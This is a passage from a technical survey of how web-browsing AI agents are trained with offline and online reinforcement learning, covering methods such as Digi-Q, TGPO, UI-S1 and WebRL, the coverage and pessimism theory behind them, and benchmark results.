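*Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) uses a small Q-function, trained by implicit Q-learning, to pick one of three browser actions that a vision-language model proposes at each step. The vision-language model gets no further training. On 590 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, this method raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 38.8% to 55.7% and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 82.4% to 88.8%. Picking randomly from the three actions gave 40.3% and 72.1%, respectively, so most of the gain came from the Q-function.

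The experiment is weaker evidence that an agent can learn without acting. Biré and colleagues collected logs with an agent that sometimes picked a candidate at random, trained a Q-function on them, and used the improved agent to collect more data. They repeated this over several rounds, so although the Q-function was trained offline, the agent improved through trial and error. The logs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B also contain 15,112 attempts, about 26 per benchmark task, so they may well come from the test tasks.

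The Q-function also made mistakes. On one flight search that the 7B agent always failed, the right action was among the three candidates about half the time. When it was, the Q-function picked it in only 27% of cases, no better than chance.

Methods called "offline" often include a stage of exploration. For example, the offline reinforcement learning baseline in *DynaWeb* (2026) began with an agent that explored web environments to gather its own trajectories.

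### Digi-Q, step by step

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, trained a Q-function for an agent that operates an Android phone by tapping and typing. These are phone tasks, but many of them take place on websites, and one of the two test sets consists of web shopping. For that set, the logs hold 1,296 attempts. The behaviour policy succeeds on 25% of the test tasks, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge model, supplies the reward. Training has four steps:

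1. Label each recorded action y = 1 if the screen changed noticeably afterwards and y = 0 if it didn't. Train a vision-language model to predict the label, with the loss −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ], where p is the probability it gives to "yes".
2. Freeze that model. Its internal representation of the yes/no answer becomes the input to a small network for the Q-function, so that the remaining value training adjusts only about 1% of the parameters.
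3. Train the Q-function by temporal differences, with the loss ( Q(s, a) − r − γV̄(s′) )². A separate network learns V with the loss ( V(s) − Q̄(s, a′) )², where a′ is an action sampled from the current policy and the bars again mark slowly updated copies.
4. For each recorded screen, sample 16 actions from a behaviour-cloned policy and find the one with the highest Q-value. Train the final policy to copy it if its advantage is positive, and skip the screen otherwise.

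Bai and colleagues added the first step because the unmodified model often incorrectly predicted whether a click would open a new page. A Q-function built on that model's features tends to rate the screen regardless of the action, which makes it useless for choosing between buttons.

Unlike implicit Q-learning, Digi-Q uses value estimates for actions that aren't in the logs. Errors in these estimates are less likely to matter because V averages over sampled actions instead of taking the maximum, and because the 16 candidate actions come from a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour. But a bad estimate can still affect the final policy. If the imitating policy gave "Pay now" a probability of 1%, the button would be among the 16 candidates about 15% of the time. If its value were still inflated, the final policy would learn to press it.

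The Web Shopping tests show how much each part contributes:

| Variant | Success on Web Shopping |
|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 25.0% |
| Advantage-weighted regression instead of step 4 | 19.4% |
| Policy gradient instead of step 4 | 37.5% |
| Monte Carlo values instead of temporal differences | 37.5% |
| Unmodified features, without step 1 | 31.9% |
| Full method | 58.0% |

The policy-gradient variant raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, whereas Digi-Q only raises probabilities. The policy-gradient results varied more than those of the other ways of training the policy, and Bai and colleagues suspect that lowering probabilities makes training unstable. Success rose steadily as the number of candidate actions went from 1 to 16, which suggests that comparing several actions on the same screen is useful.

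Advantage-weighted regression did worse than the policy that produced the data. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how conservative the method is, but the result shouldn't count against the method in general, because DigiRL, an earlier phone agent that uses it with a different value estimate, reached 47.6% on the same test set when trained offline. Filtered behaviour cloning, a strong form of copying, reached 43.8%. The full method beat that by 14 points and roughly matched a version of DigiRL that also trained online. Each evaluation used 96 tasks, so one task changes a score by about one percentage point.

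### Learning from pairs

A team can also do without a Q-function and train on comparisons. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) takes a successful trajectory x⁺ and a failed one x⁻ for the same task, and minimises

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(x⁺)/π_ref(x⁺) ) − β log( π_θ(x⁻)/π_ref(x⁻) ) ) ].

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and π_ref is the policy before this stage, usually a behaviour-cloned one. The loss falls as the new policy makes x⁺ more likely and x⁻ less likely than π_ref did.

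Comparing whole trajectories brings back the credit assignment problem. If a successful attempt and a failed one both clicked "Sort by price" on the same page, the click counts as good in one and bad in the other. In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the rate of such conflicts when every step inherits its trajectory's label. It was 38.7% in trajectories from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 real websites, and 27.0% in trajectories from 50 shopping tasks on the Chinese site Taobao.

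*Tree-Guided Preference Optimization* merges several attempts at a task into a tree. Two pages become one node if their addresses match and either the screenshots are identical or the agent has taken the same effective actions since the address last changed. The different actions that agents took from a page become branches, each with a score. An action scores higher if it lies on a short path to the goal, if a vision-language model confirms that it had the intended effect, and if its format is valid. It scores lower if it leads back to a page the agent has already visited.

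The pairs then consist of single actions on the same page, a better one a_w and a worse one a_l, with scores r_w and r_l:

L_TGPO = −( |r_w − r_l| / d_s ) · log σ(βΔ)

Δ = log( π_θ(a_w | s)/π_ref(a_w | s) ) − log( π_θ(a_l | s)/π_ref(a_l | s) ).

The number d_s is the standard deviation of the scores on that page. The fraction gives more weight to pairs whose scores are far apart. In the hotel task, choosing between a refundable and a non-refundable rate should count for more than choosing which filter to tick first.

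| Training | Online-Mind2Web (Qwen3-14B) | Taobao tasks (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 36.7% |
| Behaviour cloning | 31.8% | 70.3% |
| KTO, trajectory labels | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| KTO, labels from the tree | 34.4% | 77.6% |
| DPO, pairs from the tree | 34.0% | 72.1% |
| TGPO | 38.4% | 78.6% |

KTO learns from single examples marked good or bad. Its two rows are the best evidence for the tree because only the labels differ between them. On Taobao, most of the improvement came from behaviour cloning, and a one-point lead over KTO with tree labels means little on 50 tasks. Chen and colleagues don't describe any separation between training and test tasks, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the tasks.

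The tree is also reliable only if pages that look alike behave alike. Two checkout pages that look identical may behave differently if only one account has a saved card. Merging them would attribute to a button on one page the effects it had on the other.

### Rewarding single steps on logged screens

Many recent agents use a simpler kind of offline reinforcement learning, in which the reward is agreement with the recording. The policy samples a group of actions for a logged screen, and each action gets a reward of 1 if it matches the recorded action and 0 if it doesn't. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) then calculates each action's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight actions match, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training never carries out the sampled actions, so it doesn't need a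 website to respond.

In *GUI-Libra*, a click counts as a match if it lands anywhere inside the recorded element, and typed text counts if it shares enough words with the recorded text. This matching rule is looser than behaviour cloning, which trains the model to reproduce the exact coordinates, but it has a flaw in common with the offline benchmarks described earlier.

Yang and colleagues call such rewards *partially verifiable*, because an action that matches the recording is reliably right, but one that doesn't match may be right too. They use a penalty to keep the policy close to the behaviour-cloned model, and a scaling factor to shrink the negative advantages when few samples in the group match. If seven of eight samples match the recording, the eighth is probably wrong, but if only one matches, the other seven may include good alternatives. Together with the improved cloning stage,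 these changes raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate by 8.7 points on Online-Mind2Web and by 11.3 points on a version of WebArena-Lite. Only 14% of the steps in the cloning data came from the web, and most of the rest came from phones.

### Replaying logs as if they were live

Step-by-step training usually gives the policy a history without mistakes. At step five, that history contains the four recorded actions, while in real use it contains the agent's own four actions and reasoning. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap in *UI-S1* with what they call *semi-online* reinforcement learning.

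The policy begins on the first recorded screen and chooses an action. If the action matches the recorded one, the next recorded screen appears, and the policy's own output stays in the history. If it doesn't match, a "patch" puts the recorded action into the history and the replay continues. The final version allows one patch per attempt and ends the replay at the next mismatch. Each step earns

r = 0.1 × (valid format) + 0.4 × (right type of action) + 0.5 × (exact match),

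and the later parts count only if the earlier ones are satisfied. A step also receives credit for the rewards that follow it, up to the first mismatch after it, with a discount factor γ. The best value was 0.5, and setting γ to 0, which removes the credit for later steps, gave the worst results.

Lu and colleagues compared training methods on the same demonstrations, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. MiniWoB++ is the set of small test web pages from Liu and colleagues (2018), AITW-Web contains web tasks on an Android phone, and AndroidWorld covers phone apps.

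| Training | MiniWoB++ | AITW-Web | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 28.8% | 14.9% |
| Behaviour cloning | 46.7% | 28.5% | 21.7% |
| Step-level offline reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 19.8% | 15.7% |
| Semi-online | 57.6% | 36.3% | 30.4% |
| Behaviour cloning, then semi-online | 60.9% | 40.2% | 34.0% |

Step-level offline training left the agent worse at both kinds of web task than it was with no training. In one phone task, this agent planned to move on to the next app but then declared the task finished, an error Lu and colleagues attribute to learning each step in isolation. The semi-online agent retained the details of a receipt through 12 steps and two apps.

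Despite its name, semi-online training is offline. The policy's choices don't affect the next screen. An agent that chooses the wrong hotel still gets the recorded page for the right one, so it never practises recovering from the mistake.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *SOLAR-RL*. They sampled several actions at every recorded step, chained them into artificial attempts, and cut off each attempt at its first invalid action. Only the steps before that action could earn positive rewards. The resulting agent completed 33.7% of AndroidWorld tasks, but they didn't test it in a desktop browser.

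### When offline reinforcement learning beats copying

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022), Kumar, Hong and colleagues compared the two methods. In their analysis, and in experiments with robot arms, mazes and Atari games, offline reinforcement learning did better than cloning when rewards were sparse or the data noisy. With enough noisy data, it could even beat cloning from expert demonstrations, especially on long tasks.

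With expert data alone, the choice between cloning and learning values depends on how many situations are *critical*, meaning that only a few actions in them are good. In the hotel task, the agent can tick the filter or sort by price first, but it has to pick the right rate. Cloning trains the agent to copy the expert's choice in both situations, whereas an agent that learns values can take any good action in the first and concentrate on picking the right rate.

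The results for phones and browsers mostly fit this account. Digi-Q learned from an agent that failed most of its tasks, and clearly beat filtered cloning. TGPO also had both successes and failures to compare, and it beat cloning by 6.6 points on Online-Mind2Web. *UI-S1*'s step-level baseline had only expert demonstrations and a reward that measured agreement with the expert, so it could learn little that cloning couldn't. It did worse than cloning on AITW-Web and AndroidWorld but better on MiniWoB++.

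Better recordings can make up for a simpler method. *BrowserForge* (2026) used only behaviour cloning on a new collection of browser trajectories and raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B on Online-Mind2Web from 29.3% to 38.0%. The 8-billion-parameter *GUI-Libra* model, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, scored slightly lower, at 36.7%. *BrowserForge* credits its data for the lead, but the two agents started from different base models, and each improved on its base by 8.7 points.

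## What can recorded interactions not teach?

Reinforcement-learning theory gives a measure of how good recordings need to be, and websites fall short of its assumptions in several ways.

### Measuring coverage

Let d^π(s, a) be the share of policy π's steps in which it is in situation s and takes action a, and let μ(s, a) be the same share in the logged data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the *concentrability coefficient* of π as the smallest number C^π for which

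d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C^π for every s and a.

If π itself produced the logs, C^π is 1. If π needs an action that never appears in them, C^π is infinite.

Suppose that booking the Lisbon room takes ten steps with one right action at each, and that the behaviour policy takes the right action half the time. A policy that is always right completes the booking in every attempt, while the behaviour policy completes it in one attempt out of 2¹⁰, so the coefficient is 1,024. A log of 1,000 attempts should contain about one complete booking, with a 38% chance of containing none. If the behaviour policy is right 90% of the time, the coefficient falls to 2.9. Over 30 steps, the coefficient is about a billion for the policy that is right half the time and about 24 for the one that is right 90% of the time.

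The figure of 1,024 assumes that an attempt never returns to the path after a wrong step. If it always returned at the next page, the coefficient would be only 2. Real attempts are somewhere in between, since an agent that opens the wrong hotel can usually go back to the results. But the policy's input includes the history of the attempt, so even back on the same page, the input differs from that of an attempt without the detour. An offline method therefore relies on the network to treat the two inputs as nearly the same situation.

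Older guarantees needed much broader coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) describes one of their main assumptions as good coverage of the situations that *all* candidate policies would lead to. On a website, some candidate policies would delete the user's account, so somebody would have to delete accounts to make the logs. Covering a single good policy is far safer, because careful people can produce those logs by doing the task properly.

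### What pessimism guarantees

Pessimistic methods lower the value of actions with little evidence behind them. Conservative Q-learning is one example. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a simpler one that scores each action by its average recorded reward minus a penalty,

b(a) = √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where N(a) is the number of times the action appears in the logs, |A| is the number of actions, and δ is the accepted chance of error. An action with no recordings gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. Here is the earlier checkout page with a fourth button that one person once used successfully, and with δ = 0.1:

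| Button | Presses | Average reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Book" | 70 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| "Back to rates" | 30 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| "Book by chat" | 1 | 1.00 | 1.48 | −0.48 |
| "Pay now and save 10%" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

An agent that went by the average would choose the chat on the strength of one lucky attempt. The pessimistic agent presses "Book".

For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a pessimistic method falls short of the best policy by at most about √(SC/N), ignoring factors for the horizon and some logarithms. S is the number of distinct situations, C is the best policy's coefficient, and N is now the total number of recorded steps. A dataset with a coefficient of 1,024 therefore needs 512 times as many steps as one with a coefficient of 2 to give the same bound. The bound's absolute value means little for the web, where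 S is extremely large.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give a bound that doesn't require any particular level of coverage:

shortfall ≤ 2 · Σₜ E_π*[ Γₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Γₜ limits the error in estimating an action's value at step t, and the average is over the situations that the best policy π* would meet. It doesn't matter if the logs have few examples of actions that π* would never take, but a single gap along its path can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. If Γ is 0.02 at nine steps and 0.3 at the payment step, the shortfall could be as large as 0.96, when success is worth only 1. Jin and colleagues also prove, for a class of simplified environments, that no other method can do much better with the same data.

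Good coverage isn't always enough either. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct problems in which the coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, each situation offers only two actions, and the learner has two candidate value functions, one of which is right. The number of samples any offline method needs still grows with the cube root of the number of situations, so a site with a thousand times as many situations would need ten times the data.

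The trouble comes from what Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*. The logs include situations that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the reachable ones. On a booking site, pages that open only for hotel staff might be such situations. An online learner would never reach those pages, so it wouldn't be misled by them. A second construction uses only data that real policies could have produced, but the number of samples must still grow either with the number of situations or exponentially with the coefficient or the horizon.

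These are worst cases, so they don't predict that any particular web agent will fail. Additional assumptions can rule them out. One is *Bellman-completeness*, which means that whenever the network can represent some estimate of the values, it can also represent the training targets computed from that estimate. Enlarging the network can break this condition. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) proves that coverage of one good policy is enough if the method learns how the environment responds to actions and can represent the true responses exactly. For a booking site, the method would also have to represent how other guests behave.

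### How mistakes compound

A cloned agent learns from pages the demonstrator visited, but it has to act on pages its own actions lead to. Suppose it picks a wrong action with probability ε = 0.01 on the demonstrator's pages. If it always stayed on such pages, it would average Tε mistakes in T steps, or 0.3 in 30 steps. But its first mistake may lead to a page unlike any in the recordings, and it may then keep making mistakes until the attempt ends.

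If an agent has a chance ε of making its first mistake at each step of a T-step task, the chance that it makes one at all is at most Tε. Up to T wrong steps can result, so the average number of wrong steps is at most T²ε, or 9 in a 30-step task when ε is 0.01. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from this worst case. At the same ε, an agent that never recovered from its first mistake would average 0.5 wrong steps in a 10-step task and 4.2 in a 30-step task, about eight times as many.

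Hu and colleagues state this slightly differently, with the number of mistakes growing as Tε and the worst-case cost as T²ε. The linear count is right only for the demonstrator's pages, because the number of mistakes can also grow quadratically on the pages the agent itself reaches.

A typical web agent receives a single reward of 1 for success, so the quadratic bound doesn't apply to its success rate. An attempt that goes wrong at step five loses that reward once, whatever happens in the remaining 25 steps. The loss in success rate is therefore at most Tε, or 30 percentage points in the example.

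Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, go further and prove that the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate doesn't have to grow with the horizon at all. Their result applies when

- training minimises the logarithmic loss, as behaviour cloning of language models does;
- one network makes the decisions at every step;
- the total reward has a fixed limit;
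- the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the network is able to represent the expert's policy.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall stayed level or fell slightly as the horizon grew. Web agents meet the first three conditions, but the last is doubtful because people vary in how they use a website. When experts vary, the shortfall can again grow quadratically with the horizon if every step carries a reward.

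Harm can also accumulate at every step. An agent that is lost for 20 steps fails the task only once, but in those steps it might message three hotels and reserve two rooms. So the quadratic worst case may poorly predict how often a cloned agent fails, but still be a reasonable warning about how much damage it does when it fails.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. The agent acts, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right action, and training continues on all the labels so far. Mistakes then grow only linearly, provided the expert could recover from any wrong step with limited loss. That condition fails once the agent has paid for a non-refundable room. DAgger is also a form of online learning, since the agent has to make its mistakes somewhere before the expert can correct them.

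### What the demonstrator knew

A browser recording stores pages and actions, but not the site's databases, the state of the network or an application's memory, all of which Hu and colleagues count as part of the hidden state. It also omits information the demonstrator got elsewhere, such as from an email.

Suppose a log from another booking site contains 100 visits to the same checkout page. Sixty of the visitors worked for a company whose contract makes every rate refundable. They pressed "Pay now and save 10%", and all got what they wanted. The other 40 had no such contract and pressed "Book", and 36 of them got what they wanted. The page doesn't show who has a contract.

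A cloned agent will press "Pay now" 60% of the time, for everyone. Offline reinforcement learning does worse. It estimates a value of 1.0 for "Pay now" and 0.9 for "Book", so it always presses "Pay now", which is always wrong for a user without a contract who asked for a refundable room. A pessimistic penalty doesn't help, because the logs contain plenty of examples of both buttons. With δ = 0.1, "Pay now" still scores higher, at 0.82 against 0.69 for "Book". Collecting another million recordings of the same kind would only make the agent more confident in this choice.

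Jin and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes the data is *compliant*: the result of a recorded action must depend only on the recorded situation and action, and in the same way as when the agent acts. Here the result also depends on whether the user has a contract, which influenced the choice of button too. An online learner would press "Pay now" for both kinds of user, find that it succeeds only 60% of the time, and settle on "Book". While learning this, it would harm users without a contract.

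A company that trains on logs of its own service can record more of the hidden state. *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Apostolopoulos, 2021) describes how researchers at Facebook trained the login page of a large social network. After a failed login, the system either sends the user a recovery code or invites another try. Its input includes facts that no browser recording would show, such as how many recovery codes the user has received before. An outside team training a web agent has no access to this data.

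### When the site changes

Recordings also go out of date. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a phone agent on web-shopping tasks with data from 1 to 3 June 2024. They then ran two copies from 7 to 11 June, one frozen and the other still learning from new attempts. The frozen copy's success rate gradually fell, while the other's held up.

Bai and colleagues attribute the fall in performance to changes in websites and apps. They plot it over a few days for one agent, so it is better evidence that performance can fall quickly than of how quickly it usually falls. They also mention pop-up advertisements, login requests, shuffled search results and pages that fail to load, which would make any agent's results vary from day to day, however recent its training data.

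A newer experiment controls for this. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions that imitate different eras of web design. The articles, products and tasks are the same in every version, so a difference in success must come from the interface. In one version the search box is at the bottom of the page, and in another an icon replaces it. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to such changes, and agents that read the page as text became brittle after training on a single version.

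To remedy this, Ishmam and Marino trained on several versions. A planning model drafted a plan for each task, people revised the plans so they didn't depend on the layout, and a stronger "teacher" agent followed them on all six versions to produce new recordings. Cloning these recordings raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 20.4% to 37.7%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.7% to 27.0%. Part of the gain came from copying the teacher's written plans and notes as well as its actions. The method also needs an agent to act on each new version, which is easy on a replica, but nobody can record a redesign before it happens.

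Most website redesigns only make an agent fail, but a few could make it do harm. For example, if a "Continue" button used to open a summary page and now charges the saved card, an agent trained on the old logs could still press it, because the logs contain thousands of examples in which doing so was harmless.

### The accidents that nobody had

If demonstrators are careful, their recordings contain no accidents, which limits what an agent can learn about danger. If 70 people pressed "Book" and no harm followed, the true rate of harm is probably below about 4%. If nobody pressed "Pay now", the recordings provide no upper limit on its rate of harm. An offline method can't distinguish a button that people avoided because it's dangerous from one that they had no reason to use.

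Recordings of careful people contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. Someone who never books the wrong date never has to find the cancellation page, read the deadline and check that the refund has gone through. An agent trained to copy these people therefore has little to imitate when it does book the wrong date. Bai and colleagues found that an agent trained only on human demonstrations easily got stuck in situations outside its training data.

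Logs from clumsier agents contain more accidents and perhaps some recoveries, but collecting them means letting those agents do real damage. Human labels can identify risky actions with less damage. For *WebGuard*, Zheng and colleagues told annotators to carry out an action only if they couldn't otherwise decide how risky it was, so most of the 1,108 HIGH labels probably didn't require a risky click. But this method depends on people noticing the danger, because once annotators had marked the actions on a page that change something, everything else on it counted as SAFE by default, including any risky button they had overlooked.

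### Is offline learning safe?

Offline training is safe for websites because the learner sends them nothing. Pessimism does not fully extend this safety to the finished agent. It makes the agent avoid actions that nobody took in the recordings, and these overlap only partly with harmful actions.

| | Harmless or helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in the logs** | Ticking the cancellation filter. The agent does it. | Leaving a pre-ticked insurance box as it is. The agent does it if the reward ignores the extra charge. |
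| **Absent from the logs** | Cancelling a room booked by mistake. The agent avoids it. | Deleting the user's account. The agent avoids it. |

A pessimistic agent may avoid the button that would repair its mistake. The harmful habit in the top row is at least as worrying, because more data makes the agent more confident in it. Only a reward that accounts for the harm, or a rule that forbids the action, would remove the habit.

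Pessimism also gives no protection when everything is unfamiliar. On a site with no recordings, Rashidinejad and colleagues' method gives every button the same score of −1 and still picks one. A designer could add a rule to stop or ask the user when all the scores are low, but that rule isn't part of the guarantee.

The first live run is therefore still an experiment. The researchers at Facebook trained their candidate policies without trial and error, compared them using logged data, and then tested the best one on real users. This was reasonable because, at worst, the login page would send an unnecessary text message or annoy someone with another password prompt. A web agent with a saved card can do much more harm in its first live run because it can spend the user's money.

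### What a pretrained model already knows

A modern agent has knowledge from outside the logs, although the theory treats them as the learner's only source. Its language model was trained on many pages about non-refundable rates, deleted accounts and emails sent to the wrong person, so it can predict many accidents that the logs don't contain.

Pretraining appears to supply much of what a model would otherwise have to learn from logs. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than the Qwen2.5-7B in their main comparison. Before training on their logs, it succeeded on 61.1% of MiniWoB++ tasks and 35.2% of the simpler tasks in WorkArena, a benchmark of office software. Training it to copy all 52,000 recorded steps lowered these scores to 59.4% and 33.3%, and raised its score on WebArena-Lite only from 16.4% to 17.7%. The recordings were still useful, since training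 on 10,000 selected steps, with the reasoning rewritten in the model's own style, raised the three scores to 61.9%, 38.8% and 21.2%.

Those scores measure whether an agent can finish a task, not whether it knows what a button might damage. *WebGuard* tests that knowledge directly, and 2025 models did badly without special training. But training on fewer than 2,000 labelled actions doubled the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model, and even a 3-billion-parameter model reached 76%. The models probably already had a fair idea of what a click would do, and training taught them how Zheng and colleagues separate LOW from HIGH risk, since so few examples could hardly teach a model from scratch what buttons on the web do.

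This reply does make the missing accidents less of a problem, and it should grow stronger as models improve. It helps less with the other two gaps. Training on logs can narrow a model's existing abilities, as with the text agents that became brittle after learning one version of a site. And general knowledge covers what "Pay now" usually does, but the agent has to find out from the page or the user whether this user's employer has a contract, or whether the site changed its checkout last night.

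## How does online reinforcement learning train a web agent?

In online training, an agent acts on the website as it is that day, including the pages that its own mistakes lead to.

### One round of training

Hu and colleagues identify GRPO as the dominant method for training such agents online. On recorded screens, GRPO compares several actions for one page. In online training, it compares several complete attempts at one task. A round goes like this:

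1. The system draws tasks from a pool, such as the Lisbon booking.
2. The current policy attempts each task several times from the same starting page. It picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. A rule or a judge model gives each attempt a reward.
4. The system compares the rewards for the same task, which gives each attempt an advantage.
5. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
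6. The new policy starts the next round.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the Lisbon task and two succeed.

| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorted by price, ticked the cancellation filter, booked a refundable room | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Sorted by price, booked the cheapest room, which was non-refundable | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Sorted by price, opened a wrong hotel, went back, ticked the filter, booked a refundable room | 1 | +1 |
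| 4 | Sorted by price, ran out of steps among the results | 0 | −1 |

As with recorded screens, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so successes get an advantage of +1 and failures get −1.

Every action in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. All four attempts sorted by price, so the increases and decreases in that action's probability roughly cancel. Only the successful attempts ticked the filter, so ticking it becomes more likely. Opening the wrong hotel in a successful attempt also gets an undeserved +1, but wasted steps should occur more often in failed attempts, so training over many groups should make them less likely. Comparing attempts thus roughly addresses the credit assignment problem without a Q-function.

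If all four attempts succeed, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0 and the policy doesn't change. The same happens if all four fail, even if one of them came within a click of the right booking. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a group with mixed results is

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴.

This is 87.5% for p = 0.5 but only 19% for p = 0.05. A policy that almost always fails therefore learns from fewer than one group in five, which is a good reason to give it a warm start.

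The complete loss, in the form that *OpenWebRL* uses, is

L(θ) = −(1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ (1/|yᵢₜ|) Σₖ min( ρᵢₜₖ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜₖ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Aᵢ ).

G is the number of attempts in the group, Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, and yᵢₜ is the reasoning and action that the model wrote at step t of attempt i. The index k numbers the tokens, or word fragments, in that text. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that made the attempt.

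The clip function limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. *OpenWebRL* sets ε_low to 0.2 and ε_high to 0.28. If ticking the filter were a single token with a probability of 0.50, a positive advantage would stop raising that probability at 0.64, and a negative one would stop lowering it at 0.40. Without such limits, training could keep updating the policy on attempts that no longer resemble what it does. Two passes over each batch worked better than one, but with three passes, even with clipping, success in testing peaked early and then declined.

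### WebRL: new tasks from old failures

In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents on WebArena, whose replica websites include a shop, a forum and a map. The agents read web pages as text. Only about 1,000 training instructions with demonstrations existed for WebArena at the time, which the researchers considered far too few.

Training ran in phases. After each phase, a language model wrote new tasks by varying the instructions that the agent had just failed to carry out. A value network then estimated the agent's chance of success on each new task, and only tasks with estimates between 0.05 and 0.75 were kept. This excludes most tasks that would teach the agent nothing because they are hopeless or already easy. People also removed instructions that were clearly impossible.

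Qi and colleagues had no rule for checking the invented tasks, so they trained a judge model. It used the instruction, the list of actions and the final page to classify each attempt as a success or a failure. On 100 attempts that people had labelled, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 71% to 73% for judges based on GPT-4.

Learning new tasks can make an agent forget old ones. *WebRL* limited this by tying each phase's policy π_θ to the policy from the phase before, π_ref, with the loss

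L(θ) = E[ ( β log( π_θ(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) − A(s, a) )² ].

If we ignore the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, the loss is smallest when π_θ = π_ref · exp(A/β). For an action with an advantage of 0.3 and a probability of 2% under the old policy, the new probability is 2.7% with β = 1 and 40% with β = 0.1. In the experiments, the agent performed worse with β = 0.01 because it overfitted the latest tasks.

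A replay buffer of earlier successes also helped prevent forgetting. Without it, performance fell from phase to phase. Qi and colleagues reused only stored actions that the current policy gave a probability between about 0.5 and 0.95. The policy had little left to learn from actions above that range, and training on actions below it did the most damage.

On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, this method raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, from 4.8% to 42.4%. Cloning demonstrations raised it to 20.6%, and online learning accounted for the rest. Training that only copied successes reached just 23.0%.

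### WebAgent-R1: fresh attempts only

A year later, in *WEBAGENT-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) dropped most of these components, including the replay buffer, the trained judge and the invented tasks. After behaviour cloning, they trained their agent with a form of GRPO on 647 existing WebArena tasks, using only attempts by the current policy. WebArena's own rules determined the reward, for example by checking for a confirmation message.

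Wei and colleagues argue that training on old attempts can mislead an agent whose behaviour has since changed. Suppose the agent must log out of an account in one task and edit the user's profile in the next. If the stored attempts come from an earlier version that never logged out, they always show the profile page as accessible and contain no example of logging back in. An agent that learns from its current attempts gets locked out and has to deal with it.

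Llama-3.1-8B reached 44.8% this way. It completed only about four more of the 165 tasks than with *WebRL*, so the result mainly shows that the simpler method is no worse. Success on shopping tasks rose from 17.8% after cloning to 44.4% after online training, but success on map tasks fell from 33.3% to 23.1%. Chance may explain the fall because there are so few tasks per site, but online training doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps every skill it started with.

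Someone had to write the success rule for each of these tasks. That is feasible for a few hundred tasks on five replica websites with fixed content, but much harder for thousands of tasks on sites that change every day.

### Moving to live websites

Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) assembled 292,092 tasks on 127,645 real websites for *WebGym*. They drew on ten existing collections, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a checklist of facts for each task, and split long tasks into easier ones. An attempt earned a reward of 1 only if the screenshots confirmed every fact on the list and supported every claim in the agent's answer.

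The agent was trained by filtered behaviour cloning on its own new attempts, excluding steps that had left the screen unchanged. On test tasks from websites not used in training, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 26.2% to 42.9%. The 42.9% figure is somewhat inflated because it is the peak of a curve measured on those same test tasks.

Training on a narrower variety of websites gave worse results. When Bai and colleagues removed half of the subject areas from an earlier version of the training set-up, the peak fell from 34.5% to 31.0%, even though plenty of unused tasks remained. Shortening attempts by cutting the step limits by a third raised the peak from 38.2% to 42.9%.

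Their system can run 1,800 attempts, with 13 steps each on average, in half an hour. That is about 13 steps a second.

### OpenWebRL in detail

*OpenWebRL* used GRPO on live websites to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model. It used about 2,200 tasks from the *WebGym* collection, after removing near-duplicates, tasks that overlapped with the tests and tasks on unreliable sites. Before reinforcement learning began, the model trained briefly on 412 recordings.

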